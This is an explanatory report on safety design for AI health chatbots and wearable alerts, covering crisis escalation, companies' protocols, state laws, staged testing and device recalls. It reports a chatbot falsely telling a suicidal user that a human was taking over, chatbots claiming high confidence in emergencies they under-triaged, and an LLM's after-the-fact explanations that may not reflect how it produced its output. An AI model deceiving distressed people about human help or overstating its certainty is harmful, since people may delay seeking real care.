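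OpenAI has replaced the model since the January test. When it launched Health in ChatGPT in July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could use GPT-5.6 Sol. The company says GPT-5.5 Instant has become much better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, but the launch announcement relies on OpenAI's own evaluations, not the 60 cases.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a separate comparison of newer chatbots on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The questions were different, so the results do not show how much ChatGPT has improved since January. ChatGPT's 8 percent error rate is still too high for a system that sends urgent advice without anyone checking it.

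Good advice can also fail to help the user. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* argues that the real test of these tools will be their performance in real-world triage. It discusses the January test and a randomized study by Bean and colleagues, in which about 1,300 people used LLMs to work through medical scenarios. The LLMs alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 percent.

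### One message, from draft to safe version

Suppose the wearer in the earlier wristband example, whose sleeping heart rate was high for five nights, is a woman whose connected medical record lists a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. She stopped taking it last week, but the record has not changed. An LLM drafts this message:

> Stress is raising your heart rate, but your beta blocker is protecting you. A 5 km run tonight will bring your heart rate back down!

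Almost every part of the draft is wrong, though it is friendly and personal and would probably get good ratings. The wristband did not measure stress, the drug is no longer protecting her, and stopping it may have raised her heart rate. Stopping a beta blocker suddenly can be dangerous for people with heart disease, so a hard run is a bad suggestion. The table shows the message rewritten in five parts.

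| Part | Draft | Safe version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the system observed | "Stress is pushing your heart rate up" | "Your heart rate during sleep has been about 10 beats a minute above your usual level for five nights." |
| How sure it is | Nothing | "Your wristband can't tell why. Illness, alcohol or a change of medicine can all do this." |
| One low-risk step | "A 5 km run tonight" | "If you planned a hard workout today, consider resting instead." |
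| When to seek care | "your beta blocker has you covered" | "If you feel unwell, or this lasts another week, a check with a health professional may be helpful. If you have chest pain, faint or struggle to breathe, call emergency services now." |
| How to correct the record | Nothing | "We have a beta blocker on your list. Is that still right? Yes / No" |

The company should base any statement about certainty on tests of how often the system is right, or on a clear limit such as the wristband's inability to identify a cause, rather than asking the LLM how sure it is. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96 percent of the available ratings, including for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

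"Another week" is an example, and a clinician should set the actual period. The emergency sentence also needs legal review in the United States, because prompting a specific clinical action can take a product outside the FDA's wellness policy. If the system has reason to suspect an emergency, the emergency sentence should come first. Because the message mentions a medicine, its text should not appear on the lock screen.

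If she taps "No", the system should immediately stop basing its advice on her taking the beta blocker. It should also show a fixed, clinician-approved reply that asks whether she stopped on medical advice and, if she did not, tells her to contact her doctor or pharmacist promptly. Correcting the medication list alone would not address the possibility that she stopped the drug without medical advice.

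None of this requires an LLM. A template with blanks for the heart rate, the number of nights and the medicine would produce the same message, and a clinician could approve every word. An LLM becomes useful if she ignores the buttons and writes, "I came off those tablets last Tuesday, they made me dizzy." It can recognise this as a "No" and select the approved reply. If the company lets the LLM write its own reply, software should compare every number and medicine in it with the record, and check the suggested step against an approved list, before sending it. If either check fails, the system should send the approved reply instead.

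## Handling signs of a crisis

A message may not be enough for someone who may be suicidal or having a heart attack. A system that detects signs of such an emergency can escalate the concern, which means passing it to a human such as a relative, a clinician or the police. A mistaken escalation affects other people as well as the user, who can't undo it by changing a setting.

### Six ways to respond

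| Response | Benefit | Harm if the system is wrong | Evidence needed before acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue with care, and ask | Keeps the person talking and clarifies what they meant | A moment's awkwardness, or lost time if the danger is real | Any hint of danger |
| Show a helpline | Offers a trained human at once | Irritation, or a feeling of being brushed off | Any mention of suicide or self-harm, even an ambiguous one |
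| Alert a human reviewer | A person can recognise a joke or a piece of fiction | A stranger reads a private conversation | Signs of serious risk, and a warning to the user |
| Contact someone the user named | Brings in a person who knows them | Reveals a secret and frightens the contact | Serious risk confirmed by a reviewer, and consent given beforehand |
| Tell a parent | An adult at home can stay with the child | Punishment, or worse if home is the source of the danger | The same confirmation, and no sign of abuse at home |
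| Call emergency services | Can reach someone who can't call for help | A police visit, a forced hospital stay or an injury | Specific and imminent danger, a known location, and no gentler option that would work in time |

No trial has compared these thresholds, so the last column is a judgement.

Asking about suicide is safer than many people fear. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked. Kruzan and colleagues point out that most people with suicidal or self-injurious thoughts hesitate to disclose them and do not seek formal care. A chatbot may therefore be the only place where some people mention these thoughts. But talking to software is a weak treatment. In a meta-analysis that Kruzan and colleagues cite, digital tools reduced suicidal thoughts by about an eighth of a standard deviation,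 a result compatible with no effect, and face-to-face treatments did no better.

Showing a helpline to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, which justifies a low threshold. But the person still has to make the call. In a 2019 trial on Koko, an online mental health service, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a short automated exercise that addressed people's reasons for not calling. Those who got it were 23 percent more likely to report using the crisis services on offer, so showing only a phone number helps less than it could.

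The threshold for involving other people should be much higher. Few people who mention suicide are about to attempt it, so most alerts about an imminent attempt would be false alarms, just as they would be for a rare heart condition. A chatbot may also have only a rough location for its user, which is not enough to send an ambulance.

Some medical emergencies are easier to recognize than a suicidal crisis. If an Apple Watch detects a hard fall and its wearer then lies still for about a minute, it starts a countdown, calls emergency services and sends the location to the wearer's emergency contacts. A conscious person can cancel the call, so failing to cancel is evidence of an emergency. A suicidal person's silence is much harder to interpret, since they may have closed the app because they felt better. Automatic calls can also be false alarms. In early 2023 the New York Times reported that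 Apple's crash detection was calling dispatchers in Colorado ski country about people who had only fallen over on the slopes.

Crushing chest pain is a clear enough warning sign that a chatbot should tell a user who reports it to call emergency services before asking anything else.

### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that emailed its users whenever someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase such as "hate myself" or "tired of being alone". The people being monitored did not know about it and had not chosen who would get the alerts. Critics pointed out that a bully or a violent former partner could sign up as easily as a friend. Anyone who wanted to opt out had to contact the charity. Samaritans suspended the app after little more than a week and later closed it permanently.

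People objected to the monitoring even though the tweets were public. Software that searches every post for signs of despair is different from a friend who happens to see a sad one.

In 2017 Facebook began testing software to detect suicidal posts, and that November it extended the software to most of the world outside the European Union. People often use phrases about wanting to die as jokes, for example about homework, so the software also looked at friends' comments, such as "Are you OK?" Human reviewers assessed the posts and contacted local police in urgent cases. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that the company had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in a year.

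Facebook did not say how many of the 3,500 were in danger or what happened to them. Natasha Singer of the New York Times obtained a few of the police reports, which described mixed results. In one case, officers arrived too late. In another, a woman in Ohio told an officer that she was not suicidal, but he still required her to go to a hospital for an assessment.

Police visits can also turn violent. In the Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States since 2015, about one in five of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. That figure does not measure the risk of a welfare check, because there is no national record of how many end peacefully. The shootings are still reason enough to send a mental health team where one exists and to use police only as a last resort.

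### Anthropic: training, a classifier and a banner

Anthropic relies on the first two responses in the table. In December 2025 it described using reinforcement learning to train Claude to respond with compassion and point people towards human support. A small, separate classifier model scans conversations in the Claude app for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner lists helplines for the user's country, which the company ThroughLine supplies.

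The classifier also reacts to fiction about suicide, so a novelist may see the banner. Anthropic defends this in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, saying it would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. The banner may also link to a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Completing the plan on Koko's website takes about five minutes. Neither Koko nor the helplines receive the conversation.

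After the banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. This avoids repeatedly interrupting the novelist, but a person who dismisses the banner and then gets worse within the hour has to rely on Claude's own replies.

Those replies are less reliable in long conversations. Anthropic published the share of test cases in which three models responded appropriately:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
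| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation that an older model had begun, sometimes badly | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the gap between the first two rows matters for any chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged the same weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at the first mention of suicide, then give an answer that breaks its safety rules many messages later. A developer who tests only single messages will miss this problem.

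Anthropic's published crisis protocol does not mention contacting relatives or the police. It refers to internal procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a report from another user, but does not specify what staff may do. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, credits Claude with offering crisis resources when users signal self-harm, but advises teenagers not to use it for emotional support. Anthropic requires users to be 18 or older.

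### OpenAI: parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI also refers people to helplines, and it alerts other people. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the first of these alerts, which go to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Software flags the conversation, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the alert. OpenAI expects some false alarms but considers them better than staying silent.

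Alerts to parents are on by default once the accounts are linked, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. They include only the information needed to support the teenager's safety, and parents can't read the chats. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent then gets a notice. This is a fair compromise for most families, but it offers little to a teenager whose parent is the problem, since either the alert or the notice could provoke a confrontation. The reviewers should therefore look for signs of abuse before sending an alert, and if they find any, offer the teenager a helpline instead.

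For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) launched an optional feature on 7 May. It works in four steps:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a possible serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify this contact. It also suggests ways for the user to get in touch first.
3. Trained reviewers assess the conversation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its own target.
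4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message explaining that suicide came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no chat details.

The design avoids the main mistakes of Samaritans Radar because the user chooses the recipient and learns of a possible alert in advance. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that, under this feature, reviewers see the conversation only if the user has already been warned. The sample alert includes two points useful to a frightened friend: the system may have misread the conversation, and the friend is not responsible for keeping the person safe.

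An hour is too long if someone is in immediate danger, and the contact may be asleep. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

The feature also helps only people who have set it up. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer created a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

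Once someone is in crisis, it may be too late to ask them to choose a contact. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone in that state is unlikely to nominate a friend. People in psychologist Ursula Whiteside's support groups told her they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. It would be better to offer the feature to every adult at sign-up, as Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins also recommends.

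OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from self-harm. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company will notify the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, the document describes crisis resources, advice to seek emergency help, and alerts to parents or trusted contacts. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police for privacy reasons. A month later, it was still working out when to contact emergency services about teenagers whose parents it could not reach.

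### Figures the companies have not published

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR puts this at more than a million people a week. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own detection, so it leaves out people the software missed and people who only hinted at suicidal thoughts.

A million conversations a week is about 6,000 an hour. If each took ten minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 1,000 reviewers on duty day and night to read them all. The company describes its reviewers as a small team, so software must screen out the great majority of conversations, which makes the software's accuracy more important than how carefully the reviewers read.

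Neither company has published what share of people at risk its classifier misses, or what share of its flags are false alarms. Anthropic's percentages measure how Claude replies, not how accurately its classifier detects risk. OpenAI has admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, but has not said how often. It has also not disclosed how many alerts it has sent to parents or trusted contacts, how many were mistaken, or whether any arrived in time. On usage, it told NPR only that Trusted Contact had "good adoption", and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls.

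OpenAI could easily release some of these numbers, since it must know how often its reviewers reject a flag and how long they take. Finding out what happened after an alert is harder, but the company could ask the contacts, who have already agreed to hear from it.

### Should companies have a duty to act?

Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes her death. Supporters of a duty to act argue that a company should have to act when someone confides suicidal thoughts only to its product. A therapist who was told the same thing would have professional obligations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues more broadly for replacing companies' voluntary commitments with a legal duty of care.

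The demand grew after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, which killed eight people. OpenAI told the Canadian government that its software had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and that staff had then reviewed and banned it. The staff saw no credible and imminent planning, so they did not tell the police. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees had looked at the activity and some had wanted to call the police. Edelson is a law firm that has sued OpenAI.

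Global News reports that OpenAI has since loosened its threshold, so a user no longer has to state a target, a method and a time before the company can make a referral. The Canadian government's Bill C-34 would require chatbot services to have emergency measures for crises. According to the government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator would also issue guidelines on when to notify the national police. Parliament was still considering the bill in October 2026.

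Opponents reply that people will stop confiding in a chatbot that reports them. The best evidence comes from therapy. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 people why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist, and 70 percent feared practical consequences, above all a forced stay in hospital. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, has suggested that her daughter may have kept quiet in therapy for the same reason. If so, a reporting rule might also have kept her from confiding in ChatGPT, leaving it nothing to report.

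Reporting can also hurt the people it concerns. OpenAI has warned that officers who turn up unannounced could distress a young person. Even *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which argues for a law on reporting serious online threats, accepts that a police visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm. It proposes that experts screen each case first. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that companies would take the Canadian bill as encouragement to hand over sensitive chats, which police could then read without the judge's permission they would otherwise need.

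Tumbler Ridge is a poor guide to handling suicide risk. A possible victim of violence has a claim to protection whatever the user wants, whereas in a suicidal crisis the user is the person at risk, and losing their trust by breaching their privacy may cut off their only source of help. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because companies can have a duty to act without having a duty to report. Requiring them to ask about suicide, refer people to a helpline and offer a trusted contact addresses most of the first argument and deters few people from speaking. The case for routine referral to the police is much weaker, at least until someone measures how much it deters disclosure. OpenAI could begin by comparing what teenagers disclose before and after they link their accounts to a parent's.

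### Crisis protocols in state law

American states have so far chosen the milder duty. According to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws*, eleven had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. The laws in the table apply to companion chatbots, which can include some AI health coaches.

| State | What the crisis protocol must do | What the operator must disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service | The protocol, and from July 2027 a yearly report that includes the number of referrals |
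| New York | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service | No yearly count in the crisis provision |
| Washington, from 1 January 2027 | Identify such expressions, refer the user, and prevent content that encourages or describes self-harm | The protocol and the previous year's referrals |
| Oregon, from 1 January 2027 | Detect and respond to suicidal thoughts | Yearly referrals, and how clinical practice guides replies to users who remain suicidal after a referral |

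California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for handling signs of a crisis. Operators must report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data, and the reports must not contain personal information. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, though the law does not name any methods. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) gives the 988 crisis line as an example of a suitable referral.

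The protocol required in Washington must also cover eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. The state accepts automated or human responses (Mayer Brown, 2026). A banner can therefore satisfy the referral duty in California, New York and Washington. None of the three requires the operator to alert a relative or call the police.

The yearly counts will be the first public figures of their kind from many operators, but they will be hard to interpret. An operator that reports two million referrals may have many users in distress, or its classifier may be flagging harmless text such as crime fiction. Oregon's disclosure about users who remain suicidal, which AlgeriaTech describes, is more useful because it covers what happens when someone continues the conversation after seeing the crisis line number.

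### When nobody is watching

In most conversations with a chatbot, no human is reading. People in distress may not realise this, and the chatbot can mislead them about it. In November 2025 CNN reported on the chat logs of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had died by suicide that July and whose parents were suing OpenAI. ChatGPT had told him that a human was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether it could do that, it replied that it could not.

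A false promise of this kind is worse than no promise, because a person who believes that help is coming may wait for it and not call anyone. A system without human monitoring should state that plainly, in fixed text that the model can't alter:

> I'm an AI. No person is reading this, and I can't call anyone for you. If you might act on these thoughts, call or text 988 now, or call 911 if you are in immediate danger. Is there someone who could be with you tonight?

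The phone numbers are for the United States, and the system should replace them with local ones. It should also leave out phrases such as "we're here for you" and "hang on", which suggest that somebody is present. Devices should likewise avoid implying capabilities they lack. Apple, for example, tells users that its watch cannot detect heart attacks.

If the person stops replying, the system should not assume they are safe. It should hold back routine prompts, as after any urgent alert, and leave the crisis numbers on the screen. If the company alerts someone, it should report only what it knows: "We sent Ana a message at 10:42. We don't know whether she has seen it. Please don't wait for her to reply before calling 988."

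## Testing for harm before and after release

A crisis protocol or a prompt to take a walk can seem sound when it is designed and still fail with its first real user. A company can catch many faults by testing in stages, starting with tests in which nobody receives a message. Some harms are too rare or too slow to appear before release, so the company has to keep looking for them afterwards.

### The order of tests

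| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay past data | How many messages the system would send, to whom, and how it handles gaps in the data | How people would respond to messages they never got |
| Run silently on live data | Faults in the live data, unsafe advice, missed cases | Whether anyone would worry, see a doctor or mute the app |
| Send to a small consenting group | Confusion, annoyance, common harms | Rare harms, and effects on people unlike the volunteers |
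| Expand in steps, with stopping rules | Less common harms, differences between groups | Very rare harms, and harms that take years |

A team can replay a year of records through the system with little effort and find, for example, that it would have sent one person 40 prompts in a week. If an earlier system chose at random whether to send, as in a micro-randomized trial, the team can also estimate how well a new rule would have worked. The team keeps the moments when the old system did what the new rule would do, and gives more weight to choices the old system rarely made. A message that the old system had a 25 percent chance of sending counts four times. *AI as an intervention* calls this method off-policy evaluation and recommends it alongside silent trials. The method can't evaluate choices the old system never made, such as a prompt at 11 pm if the app never sent anything after 10.

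In a silent run, the system receives live data and composes messages but does not send them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why testing on past data is not enough. The team's model used ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage. On past images it had an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. On new patients, whose doctors did not see the predictions, it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney at the threshold the team had chosen.

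The failure was mainly due to the file format. The team had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Adjusting for the new patients' younger age and for the side of the body barely helped, but saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The corrected model did at least as well on another group of patients. A change to a watch's sensor software could cause a similar failure in a health alert, and retesting the alert on old data would not reveal it.

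Clinicians should judge each unsent message from the information the system had and the text it would have sent. They also need a random sample of moments when it would have sent nothing, because otherwise they can't find missed cases. Two clinicians should rate each case separately, since experts often disagree about severity. Before the test starts, the team must decide what to do if the system detects that someone is in danger. The researchers in the Japanese blood pressure study did not pass on the cardiologists' findings. A company should tell the person about a finding as serious as atrial fibrillation, and ask for permission to do so when people join.

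Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the kidney study, wants silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. The case for requiring them is strong for warnings about the heart or advice on medicines. Suggestions to take a walk need less testing, perhaps a week-long silent trial to check how many messages the system would send and find the worst wording.

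### From volunteers to a wider release

Cheng and colleagues plan to test new messages from the mental health chatbot Wysa in a small trial before running larger ones. They intend to enrol 58 people for four weeks and give half of them the new messages. They want to learn how often each rule is triggered and whether people respond, and they will interview some participants. They then plan 12-week trials with about 121 and 175 people.

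Such a pilot can't establish safety. Even if none of the 29 people who get the messages comes to serious harm, the true rate of such harm could be as high as one in ten. The trials also exclude people with frequent active suicidal thoughts, which is sensible at this stage. But a company that later sells the product to everyone will be sending messages to this group without having tested them on it. The company should either run a supervised trial with that group or keep them out of the feature.

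After the pilot, the company can expand in steps, for example from 300 users to 3,000 and then 30,000. Choosing at random who gets the feature first creates a comparison group without permanently denying anyone the messages. Expanding in steps also limits the damage from a fault. In August 2025 Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors for people with diabetes, found that a new version of its G6 Android app could shut down without warning and stop all alarms. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA highlights new Class I recall for Dexcom CGM app* reports that Dexcom halted the rollout as soon as it identified the problem. RegDataLab (2025) lists 333 affected units.

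The team should write its stopping rules before it sends the first message, when nobody is under pressure to defend a launch date.

| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| One message that discourages emergency care or encourages self-harm | Stop that type of message at once |
| A death or hospital stay that a message may have contributed to | Stop expanding until an outside clinician has reviewed it |
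| A false alarm rate in any group 50 percent above the rate in the silent run | Pause alerts for that group and look for the cause |
| Twice as many people leaving as in the comparison group | Send fewer messages and test again |

Someone who is not responsible for the product's growth should have the power to apply these rules. Frequent checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests accumulating results ten times and stops whenever a difference passes the usual 5 percent significance level, a harmless system has about a 19 percent chance of failing. That risk is reasonable when the possible harm is serious. A team that wants to announce a benefit early should use a stricter level.

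### Which harms to count

App use and step counts are easy to collect, so they tend to become the results of a trial. Measuring harm takes more planning.

| Harm | What to measure | How the figure can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | People without the condition who get an alert in a year | An error rate per check hides repeated alerts |
| Delayed care | Time from first symptoms to seeing a professional | Following only people who got an alert leaves out the falsely reassured |
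| Distress | Anxiety before a message, a few days after it and months later | A single survey can't separate a brief fright from lasting worry |
| Unnecessary visits | Appointments and tests that a message prompted and that found nothing | People forget visits, so medical records are better where people agree to share them |
| Muting and dropout | People who silence messages or leave, and the other warnings they lose by doing so | An average among remaining users leaves out the most annoyed |

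The company should break each result down by age, sex, language, disability and existing illness, and also by skin tone for optical sensors. In the kidney study, the corrected model caught more than 90 percent of blockages in every group the researchers checked. Its specificity stayed above 50 percent but varied much more between groups. Families in some groups would therefore have faced more false alarms, a difference that sensitivity alone would not have shown.

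Liu and Liu propose reporting the rates of unsafe advice and successful crisis referrals for each group, and deciding in advance how large a difference between groups triggers an audit. This is harder with small groups. If only 60 of 3,000 users have heart failure, one bad outcome among them is a rate of 1.7 percent, which could be chance. The team should read every such case instead of waiting for the difference to become statistically significant.

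### How rarely trials report harm

An adverse event is any unwanted medical or psychological event during a study, whether or not the product caused it. Trials of mental health apps often don't report on them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials did. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* looked at 23 registered trials that had published both a protocol and results. Sixteen mentioned adverse events somewhere, but only six reported them in the main results paper.

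Testing for harm is no better in studies of young people using tools without human support. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies published between 2019 and 2024. Twelve described how researchers looked for adverse events, and eight reported results. Three others suggested that no harm had occurred but did not explain how researchers had checked.

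Two studies relied on participants to report distress unprompted. That is a weak method for a self-guided tool, because nobody is there to notice a person who says nothing. It can still reveal harms that are easy to overlook. In one, a study of the wellbeing app Whitu, three participants reported feeling overwhelmed by parts of the app. One complaint was about feeling worse after being unable to name three supportive people. An unsolicited suggestion to call a friend could hurt a lonely person in the same way. Researchers would have to ask every participant to find out how common such reactions are.

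Munir and colleagues suggest that some researchers assume short, self-guided programmes carry little risk, or fear that questions about harm will put people off. But most trials already collect symptom scores, so reporting how many people got worse would take little extra work.

Those figures have to be compared with rates among people who didn't use the apps. The 2024 review combined results from 13 groups of app users and found that 6.7 percent deteriorated. People in the comparison groups were at least as likely to get worse, so this is no evidence that the apps caused the decline. The finding offers only limited reassurance, because it comes from the minority of trials that published enough data to be included.

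The adaptive programmes most like unsolicited health messages have similar gaps. Guan and colleagues found at least one methodological concern in every study of such programmes for people aged 10 to 25. They often could not tell whether a study lacked a safeguard or had failed to describe it. The studies also reported so little about ethics that parents and schools can't use them to tell which programmes handled consent or risk well. Groups that got the adaptive messages often got extra summaries and feedback too, so it is hard to attribute any benefit or harm to the messages alone.

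### What zero events in 3,000 users means

A company may report that 3,000 people used its system and none came to serious harm. If *p* is the true chance of harm for each person and *n* is the number of people, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

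If a test of 3,000 users finds no cases of serious harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious harm is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a test of this size would find no cases about one time in 20.

| Users with no serious event | Upper 95% bound | Equivalent in a million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
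| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But the calculation assumes that the company heard about every case. If it learns of only half, the bound doubles to 2,000 in a million. If those 3,000 people used the system for a month each and the risk stays constant, the bound for a full year is about 12,000 in a million. If 300 of them were over 75, the bound for that age group is 10,000 in a million.

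Many serious health events also happen without any app, so a trial has to detect an increase over the usual rate. If one person in 1,000 would go to hospital during the trial anyway, the company would need about 23,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Few companies will run a trial that large before release, so a wide release is partly a safety test, even if the company doesn't treat it as one.

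### Glucose alerts that did not sound

Dexcom's handheld receivers display readings from a glucose sensor and sound an alert if blood sugar goes dangerously low or high. On 12 May 2025 the company began recalling more than 700,000 receivers worldwide because their speakers could fail. Defective foam or an assembly error could make the speaker lose contact with the circuit board, according to MedTech Dive (2025). The receivers could still vibrate and show the alert on screen, but that may not wake a sleeping user.

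FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* puts the recall in the most serious class and lists at least 56 injuries and no deaths. The severe events reported to Dexcom included seizures and loss of consciousness, and the company said everyone had recovered. In an updated notice on 9 June 2025, Dexcom told customers to test the speaker every time they charged the receiver, and warned that a speaker that passed could still fail later.

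Dexcom put the reported rate of the fault at 0.015 percent. At that rate, a trial with 3,000 receivers would have had a 64 percent chance of finding no cases, and a trial would have needed about 20,000 receivers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The true rate was probably higher, because someone who sleeps through low blood sugar may never learn that an alert should have sounded.

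Software can fail silently too. In July 2025 Dexcom warned users of its G7 and ONE+ phone apps that the apps might not alert them if the sensor's transmitter failed. According to FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction*, the app stopped reporting glucose and showed a message such as "No active sensor", which users would see only if they looked. Dexcom had received no reports of injury, but the design let users assume that no alert meant safe blood sugar when nothing was measuring it.

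A phone can block an alert even when the app works. In February 2025 the FDA warned that a focus mode, wireless earphones or an operating system update could stop diabetes alerts from reaching people, and that missed alerts may have contributed to deaths. It advised users to check their settings at least once a month and after any such change. Developers should therefore test the whole path from the sensor to the user's ear, on a locked phone at night with headphones connected. The system should also alert users when it stops working. For example, if a watch that monitors heart rhythm has sent no data for two days, its owner should get a message that monitoring has stopped.

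However, stopping a device because of a suspected fault can also be unsafe. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports the recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps that can detect a blockage where none exists. The pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. By 28 October 2026, the company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. This total can't show that false alarms are worse than silent speakers, because the numbers of devices and the periods differ. But a false alarm is much more dangerous when the device acts on it.

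### Logs, complaints and incident review

When a message causes harm, someone has to find out why the system sent it. The log for each decision should record:

- the data the system used, with the time each item arrived;
- the versions of the app, the model and the LLM's instructions;
- the score, the threshold and any random choice between options;
- the exact text, and the checks it passed;
- the person's permissions at that moment;
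- whether the phone received and displayed the message, and what the person did next.

The log must include decisions not to send a message, or nobody will be able to investigate a missed warning. An LLM's later explanation is no substitute for the log. Liu and Liu caution that such explanations can sound plausible without reflecting how the model produced its output. The logs are sensitive health records, and a court may order the company to disclose them, so the company should restrict who can read them and delete them on a fixed schedule.

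Each message also needs a simple way to complain, such as a link labelled "This was wrong or upsetting" that opens a form. The form should accept a sentence in ordinary language and include a question about whether anyone was hurt. A person should read every report of injury the same day.

Take a complaint that the system told a woman with a fever to go for a run. The reviewer might proceed as follows:

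1. Block that type of message and preserve the log.
2. Rerun the decision with the same data and software version. If the result varies, as it can with an LLM, rerun it many times.
3. Search for everyone who received similar advice under similar conditions, and warn those who may still act on it.
4. Find the cause, which might be that the fever was recorded in a part of the app the model couldn't read.
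5. Fix it, add the case to the permanent test set, and tell the woman what happened.

The third step, monitoring, matters most because one complaint may represent hundreds of people who had the same problem but did not report it. There is little evidence on how well such monitoring works. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 relevant studies of medical AI, few of which examined systems in live use. They conclude that monitoring is more useful when a finding leads to a set corrective procedure. Monitoring also protects people only if someone has the authority to act on the findings.

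### Reporting to regulators

Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to regulators. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or about a malfunction that could do so if it happened again. It has five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. EU rules set a limit of 15 days for most serious incidents, ten for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two for a serious threat to public health. Patients can also report problems to the FDA voluntarily.

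If a wellness app falls outside the legal definition of a device, the device rules don't require its maker to report problems to the FDA, even if the maker learns that a vague heart rate notice has sent thousands of healthy people to clinics. Liu and Liu would base oversight on what a product enables people to do rather than on how its maker markets it. Until the law changes, a wellness company can adopt the reporting deadlines for devices as internal rules and publish a yearly count of complaints, injuries and corrections.

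### Testing again after an update

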